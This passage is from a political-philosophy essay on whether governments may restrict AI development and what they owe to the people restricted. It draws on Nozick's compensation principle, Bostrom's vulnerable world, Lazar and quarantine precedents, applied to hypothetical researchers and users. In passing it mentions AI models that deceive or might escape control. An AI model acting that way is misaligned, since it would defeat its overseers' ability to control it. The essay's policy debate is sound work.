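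Yudkowsky and Soares would avoid much of this problem by banning everyone, including governments, from building superintelligence. In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, they argue that states already regulate many things and have banned chemical weapons, so banning one more technology would hardly change their power. They also think acting now would keep enforcement modest, because frontier training still needs huge numbers of specialised chips. If better chips and algorithms eventually made the same work possible on a laptop, governments would have to monitor laptops.

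This is a good answer to Howard, because no company would have a superintelligence to monopolise if the ban worked. It is a weaker answer to people who fear surveillance, since someone would have to enforce the ban for as long as it lasted. Nuclear treaties, which Yudkowsky and Soares also cite, are a mixed precedent. They did not lead to totalitarianism, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their bombs while the other members gave up the right to build any.

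### Who holds the power, and how they use it

People might object to a control regime even if it would prevent a catastrophe and its officials were kind and competent. Lazar (2024) argues in *Automatic Authorities* that when some people have power over others, this raises presumptive objections based on individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination. He thinks a good purpose may override these objections, but that fully answering them also requires the right people to exercise the power in the right way.

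Lazar's example is a decision that Apple and Google made during the covid pandemic. Health authorities wanted phone apps that would help their staff trace infected people's contacts, which required collecting some private information centrally. The two companies supported only a more private system that could not do this. Lazar argues that the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries, and he leaves open whether the companies balanced privacy and health correctly.

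Lazar is writing about power that people exercise through AI, but the same standards apply to power over AI. Anthropic may have been wise to keep its Mythos models from the general public, but it was not elected. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had a better claim to decide because he served an elected government, though he used his power in a worse way. Lazar wants people in authority to treat like cases alike, explain their decisions, and face challenges and review. Lutnick's letter immediately stopped Anthropic from serving foreigners and gave no details of the threat.

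Plan A would do well on explanation, because anyone could examine the research behind a decision, but badly on procedure. In the AI Futures Project's own scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after their release. Chinese regulators approve it and American regulators object. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the Americans accept one too. Kokotajlo replied that he would welcome a better procedure and that even this one would improve on the present. He may be right, but a company would find it hard to contest a ban reached this way.

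Dewi objects to who makes the decisions. Lazar holds that the more an institution shapes people's lives, the more its authority should come from those people, and Indonesians would have almost no say in a regime run from Washington and Beijing. A treaty that Indonesia could freely join and leave would have a better claim to her obedience. But if countries could leave whenever they liked, a company could move to one that had left, and the ban would stop working. Perhaps the danger would be serious enough to override her objection, but the objection would still be valid.

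Lazar also measures power by how strongly it affects people, how much of their lives it covers and how many people are subject to it. An official who can veto a giant training run has great power over a few companies in one part of their business, while one who can read everyone's conversations has power over almost everything that hundreds of millions of people do. So a state could justify the veto without being able to justify reading the conversations.

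### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The best-known argument for much more surveillance is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it unless something prevents this.

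Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would eventually fail, because any bright student could work out the method. Governments could not remove all glass and metal from the world. A few people would always want to destroy a city, so many cities would be lost, and the survivors might accept informers and constant police raids.

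He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, no one can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. To be safe against every invention that could make mass destruction as easy as building a bomb in a kitchen, a civilisation would need real-time surveillance everywhere, perhaps before the invention appeared.

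Bostrom claims that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. He also says that the hypothesis doesn't settle whether more surveillance would be a good idea, since other considerations matter. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

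Training a frontier model today is much more like building a real atomic bomb than an imaginary one made in a kitchen. A real bomb requires several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, and a frontier model requires thousands of chips. Governments can control the material and the chips without watching everyone. Bostrom himself suggests narrower protections for biology, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anybody buy the machine that makes it. Dewi already gets her AI in a similar way.

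An open-weight model that could help an amateur make a pandemic virus would come closer to the kitchen bomb. Once copies had spread, the police could not find them all without searching many private computers. People who dislike surveillance therefore have a reason to accept some control over releasing such a model.

### Two outcomes nobody could undo

Controls may make a catastrophe less likely and an entrenched abuse of power more likely. Whether they are worthwhile depends on the size of both changes, which people with different expectations about AI will estimate very differently. The table uses invented figures and, for simplicity, assumes that the two outcomes are equally bad and cannot both happen, so we can add their chances.

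| What someone believes | Catastrophe, without and with controls | Entrenched abuse, without and with controls | Either, without and with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is near | 10%, 5% | 5%, 7% | 15%, 12% |
| AI will remain an ordinary technology | 0.1%, 0.05% | 1%, 3% | 1.1%, 3.05% |
| Superintelligence is near, and an open race would leave one winner | 10%, 5% | 10%, 7% | 20%, 12% |

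With the first set of beliefs, controls are worthwhile unless a permanent dictatorship would be more than two and a half times as bad as the catastrophe. With the second, controls are worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be more than 40 times as bad as the dictatorship. Plan A's supporters hold something like the third set, on which controls reduce both dangers and there is no trade-off between them. Many of their critics hold something like the second.

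Buterin says he would side with the critics if he were sure that AI was an ordinary technology, and would be closer to Plan A if he were sure that superintelligence would arrive by 2030, but he is sure of neither. By the table's figures, someone torn between the first two views should favour controls if they think the first has more than about a 39 per cent chance of being right.

Both sides warn of irreversible harm. Supporters of controls say that nobody can recover from extinction. Howard answers that regulations that concentrate power may also be impossible to undo. He cites leaded petrol, which poisoned people for decades because companies made money from it. Past dictatorships have usually ended, as Spain's did in the 1970s, and often because soldiers or officials stopped obeying. A ruler with AI systems to watch the population and do the officials' work might not depend on anyone's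 obedience. A future dictatorship might therefore not be as temporary as past ones, but extinction is still more certain to be permanent.

If irreversibility counts both for and against restrictions, it favours controls that a later government could easily dismantle. A register of data centres is fairly easy to abolish, but taps on everyone's conversations are harder to remove, because the people who would have to remove them could use what they had learned to stay in office.

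Buterin also suggests that the two sides agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 per cent or an extraordinarily severe pandemic. Both sides could accept this, since critics expect that these events won't happen and supporters expect that they will. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have ignored supposed red lines before. A legislature could make the agreement firmer by passing the controls now, to take effect only if the events occurred. But a pandemic that triggered the controls would already have killed a great many people, and there might be no such warning of a superintelligence.

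## What is owed to people restricted without fault

Suppose a restriction passes every test so far. The danger is real, no milder measure would work, and officials do not abuse their powers. Marta still loses her experiments, and she has done nothing wrong. A justified restriction may leave a debt to the people it burdens, as the firefighters' broken door did.

### Nozick's driver

Nozick's principle of compensation is the best-known account of what is owed to people restricted without fault. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he gives the example of a driver with epilepsy, who might have a seizure and kill someone or might never hurt anybody. Since nobody can tell which, Nozick asks why the driver should bear the whole burden of other people's ignorance. Where almost everyone gets about by car, a ban puts him at a disadvantage because he has to pay for taxis. Nozick concludes that his neighbours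 may forbid him to drive only if they compensate him for this disadvantage.

Nozick argues that people may have a right to stop someone who is not at fault, on condition that they compensate him. Their options are therefore not limited to stopping him and owing him nothing, or leaving him alone.

Nozick does not think that those who impose a restriction owe something to everyone they stop. A man who plays Russian roulette on his neighbours is owed nothing for having to stop, and neither is a manufacturer who is forbidden to use a cheap but dangerous process. Nozick first tried to separate these cases from the driver's by limiting the principle to activities that nearly everybody does. But the manufacturer could reply that he is earning a living, which nearly everybody does. So Nozick turned to disadvantage, which he measures against "the normal situation". A manufacturer who loses his most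 profitable option but has other ways to make money is worse off than he might have been, but not disadvantaged. If the dangerous process were his only possible livelihood, he might have a claim.

In an invented example, taxis cost the driver $3,000 a year more than his car did. He also loved driving, so he would need $5,000 to feel no worse off. His neighbours value their extra safety at $20,000, so he could ask for anything up to that if they had to buy his agreement. Nozick requires them to pay him only the $3,000.

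Nozick rules out the market price because the neighbours would be no worse off if the driver did not exist. A baker's customers are better off for having a baker, so the baker may bargain for a share of the benefit. Someone who merely stops endangering people has no such claim. It is harder to see why $3,000 is enough and not $5,000. Nozick thinks two considerations conflict. People may stop a dangerous activity, which suggests paying nothing, but this driver might never have hurt anyone, which suggests paying in full. Handfield, in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, reads "disadvantage" as an objective measure that ignores what a particular person values, so the driver gets his taxis but nothing for the lost pleasure of driving.

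If taxis cost the driver $25,000 more than his car, the neighbours would presumably refuse to pay, and he could keep driving. Nozick thinks this is the right result, because the ban would have cost the driver more than it was worth to the neighbours.

British practice comes fairly close to the principle. An applicant with epilepsy can get a car licence after a year without a seizure (Epilepsy Society, 2020), and English councils give free off-peak bus travel to people who cannot have a licence for medical reasons.

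The driver is dangerous because of what might happen to him at the wheel. Nozick takes a different view when the danger depends on someone's later decision to do wrong. He counts gun control laws among "preventive restraints", and argues that such a restraint is impermissible if the person has not yet made the wrongful decision that others fear. He leaves open whether even full compensation would change that. His principle is therefore a better fit for a developer whose system might escape than for people whom officials cannot tell apart from terrorists. But anyone who thinks the state may restrict those people too has even more reason to compensate them, because, unlike the driver, they would cause the feared harm only if they chose to do wrong.

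### Objections to the principle

Nozick admits that he has no theory of disadvantage, and Rabinowitz shows how much trouble this causes. Nozick does not say whether the normal situation is the average in a person's own society, or what to do about someone who was already below that level and took the risk to reach it.

Wealth also affects what is owed, in strange ways. In one of Rabinowitz's examples, some very poor people move next to a factory and demand that its owner make it safe or close it. He cannot afford safer methods, so he loses the factory. They owe him nothing, even though he was there first, because with his skills he will find other work. In another example, poor people use donated money to open a factory with the same dangerous process. To stop them, the neighbours would have to lift them out of poverty. The neighbours probably can't, so the factory runs until its owners are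 comfortable. By this reasoning, a struggling start-up would have a better claim than Google to run a dangerous model.

The second example is a good reason to amend the principle so that the state can stop a serious danger at once and pay the compensation it owes later. Nozick himself goes partway towards this. He lets a poor farming community restrain dangerous people without fully compensating them, provided that everyone else gives up enough to end up about equally badly off.

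Vallentyne (2006), in *Robert Nozick, Anarchy, State and Utopia*, objects that payment may not be enough. He imagines that a thief has your wallet, and you carefully check that it is yours and take it back with minimal force. If a protection agency stops you because it does not know how reliable your methods are, he thinks it violates your rights even if it pays you. Marta could make the same objection if her machines really are safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* makes the related point that compensation can make up for a person's loss without undoing the wrong of using her as a means. This objection seems more serious when the state takes something from a person for others to use. Nobody uses Dewi by cutting off her subscription, since the people it protects would be just as safe if she had never existed.

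Nozick needed the principle for a larger argument, that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, maintains that it fails at every step. Even if Warren is right, we can still think the driver's neighbours owe him his taxi fares.

### What Marta, Owen and Dewi could ask for

Marta's claim is weak on Nozick's terms. She has a university post and could study something else, so a ban on training deceptive models might leave her no worse off than most computer scientists. An objective measure would not include how much this research matters to her.

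That seems wrong, and a distinction Handfield draws helps explain why. Some rights give people benefits that are easy to replace. One banknote is as good as another, so it is fair to repay a lost one with its face value. Other rights, such as freedom of movement, give benefits that hardly anything else can replace. Marta's freedom of inquiry is closer to freedom of movement, because money would not replace what she could have learned about why models deceive. She could reasonably ask for supervised access, through either a permit to continue under inspection or time in a secure public laboratory. A laboratory run by an AI company would be a poor substitute, because the company could refuse experiments that might embarrass it.

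Owen's loss is mostly financial. Suppose he earns $150,000 a year from his company and, if a ban closed it, would need six months to find a job paying $110,000. Nozick would probably not count the lower salary as a disadvantage, but he might count six months without an income. The state could pay Owen for those months or give him a year's notice. Unless the danger is too urgent to wait, notice is better because it would cost the state less and give the clinics time to find another supplier. If his existing models are harmless, the state should also let him keep supporting them.

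Dewi's claim depends on who else loses the model. Nozick suggests that being disadvantaged may mean being hampered in some activity compared with other people. Dewi is hampered in this sense if only foreigners lose access, but not if every engineer does. If only foreigners do, she could ask for an equivalent service, such as the same model with a stricter filter. If that is too dangerous, the state that cut her off could at least require her provider to refund her, keep an older model running and give her time to finish her current calculations.

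### Lost profits, and who should pay

A company that loses the chance of vast profits is not disadvantaged in Nozick's sense if it can still make money in safer ways. Investors might answer that they spent billions under the old rules. Taxi owners have a similar complaint, having lost heavily when cities let in app-based rivals, but Wyman (2017), in *Taxi Regulation in the Age of Uber*, finds no general economic case for governments to compensate them. AI investors have even less reason to be surprised by new rules, since the head of Anthropic was publicly warning of catastrophe by 2023. A company would have a stronger claim if it had built a data centre because a government promised it could train AI there.

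Nozick would have the people a restriction makes safer compensate the people it restricts. If it protects the whole world, everyone owes a share. Compensation of $10 billion, divided equally, would cost each person about $1.20. Even that is hard to justify to a fisherman in Surabaya who has never used AI. Rich countries could pay his share without much sacrifice, but each would be just as safe if another country paid, so the countries that agree on a restriction should also agree beforehand on how to divide the cost.

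Some people gain more than safety from a restriction. Rabinowitz considers a community that bans a risky activity partly to attract new industry, and concludes that Nozick must apparently require extra compensation, though he never says how much. The same reasoning applies to an export control that also helps American engineers win contracts over Dewi, and to licensed AI companies, which gain whenever a rule keeps out their competitors. A levy on those companies would be a fair way to pay for Marta's laboratory.

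### The comparison with quarantine

Public health officials have long confined people who have done nothing wrong. In 1907 New York officials isolated Mary Mallon, a cook who carried typhoid without feeling ill. They released her in 1910 after she promised to stop cooking. She tried laundry work, which paid less, then went back to kitchens under a false name. After an outbreak at a hospital where she cooked, officials confined her again in 1915 and kept her on an island until she died in 1938.

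Mallon was to blame for breaking her promise, but the city had asked her to give up her trade without giving her another that paid as well. Ross Upshur, a Canadian doctor and bioethicist, argued in 2002 that public health measures should meet a condition of reciprocity: a society that asks people to bear a burden for others' health must help them bear it. During the SARS outbreak the next year, Ontario passed a law to protect the jobs of people who missed work because of quarantine. Nozick went further, writing that perhaps the only adequate compensation for innocent people held in preventive detention would be to house them somewhere with resort hotels and recreational facilities.

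Reciprocity gives Marta a stronger claim to help than Nozick's principle does, because it does not depend on whether she falls below some normal standard of living. If the state asks her to stop for everyone's sake, it should help her continue her work safely. Helping her is also practical, because a researcher with access to a good public laboratory has little reason to hide a computer in her garage. Similarly, a better-paid job might have kept Mallon from working as a cook.

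Quarantine is an imperfect comparison. It takes away much more freedom than any AI rule does, but it usually ends soon. For SARS it lasted about ten days, after which officials knew whether a person was infected. A pause on AI has no such period, and one lasting until 2040 could take up much of Marta's career. Quarantine also applies to people who may have been exposed to a disease. Dewi is more like a healthy person during a general lockdown, whom officials restrict only because they cannot test everyone.

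### Treating restricted people alike

People often accept a burden more readily if others in the same position bear it too. A government that treats Dewi differently from an American engineer needs a reason connected with the danger. One possible reason is that American courts can punish an American who misuses a model but may never reach someone in Surabaya. This justifies asking more of her, such as proof of identity or an employer's guarantee, but not refusing her no matter what she proves. Nor does this reason apply to a foreigner who lives and works in California, where the courts can reach him as easily as his neighbours.

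Suppose ten companies, some established and some new, want to train frontier models, but the total risk would be acceptable only if five did. Nozick considers a similar problem about people who enforce justice privately, and denies that any person or group is entitled to choose who may continue. He suggests that the enforcers might agree among themselves to allot a limited number of enforcement rights at random, and perhaps let people sell them.

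Giving all five places to the existing leaders would reward the companies that created most of the risk. An auction would probably have the same result, because those companies have the most money. A lottery treats everyone equally but might choose a reckless company over a careful one. A lottery among companies that pass a demanding safety test would be fairer, with licences that expire so that the losers can try again. Experience should count in a company's favour only to the extent that it shows the company is careful. The state would also have to forbid the sale of places or reserve some for public research, because otherwise the richest companies would buy them all.

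Governments may want to exempt themselves from these restrictions. Most people accept that an army may have missiles that private citizens may not, because soldiers answer to an elected government. That accountability is a reason to trust the army more not to misuse AI deliberately, but it gives little reason to expect fewer accidents, since a military model could escape as easily as a commercial one. Nozick would allow no special exemption, because he thinks a protective agency has only the rights that individuals transfer to it. If officials tell Marta to stop because nobody can control such systems, and then build one themselves, she has good reason to doubt that they believe what they told her.

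### Reasons, appeal, expiry and review

Officials will sometimes restrict people they should have left alone. Vallentyne thinks a state can still be legitimate if it carefully gathers information about which methods are reliable, approves those with strong evidence, and is cautious about using force when the evidence is unclear. He writes about private enforcement of rights, but a harmless party could demand the same of an AI regulator.

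If officials explain a restriction to Marta, she can find out whether its purpose applies to her. If they tell her that they fear theft of her model's weights, she can improve her security or show them the protections she already has. Without a reason, she can only guess what worries them. Officials may need to keep some intelligence secret, but they can usually give her a summary, or show the full evidence to a judge or a lawyer with security clearance.

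An appeal lets someone outside the agency correct its mistakes. British drivers who lose their licences on medical grounds, for example, can take the decision to court. But a court that only checked whether officials had applied the rule correctly would be little use to Marta, because an over-inclusive rule does cover her. The appeal body needs the power to grant exemptions. It should also be quick and cheap, since Owen's company, unlike a large one, probably could not survive a two-year case. Dewi could hardly afford a foreign lawyer, so her provider or a group of customers should be able to appeal for her.

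An expiry date requires officials to justify the restriction again, so harmless people do not have to campaign to remove it. This helps Dewi most, because she has no vote. But renewal can become a habit. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979. It lapses each year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than 40 years. An expiry date therefore protects people better if officials must publish new evidence for each renewal. An expiry date can also be dangerous, because a legislature might let a necessary ban lapse through deadlock. For a very grave danger, a short extension while legislators decide would be safer than letting the ban expire.

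Review lets officials change a restriction when the evidence changes, without waiting for the expiry date. The British driving rule does this for individuals, because a year without a seizure is good evidence about that driver. A year without a catastrophe is much weaker evidence about frontier AI, since next year's models will be different. Owen might therefore wait a long time for permission to alter the newest models, though officials could release older ones to him as they learned more about them. Marta should not have to wait so long, because an inspector can check whether her machines are offline before anyone knows how dangerous the newest models are.
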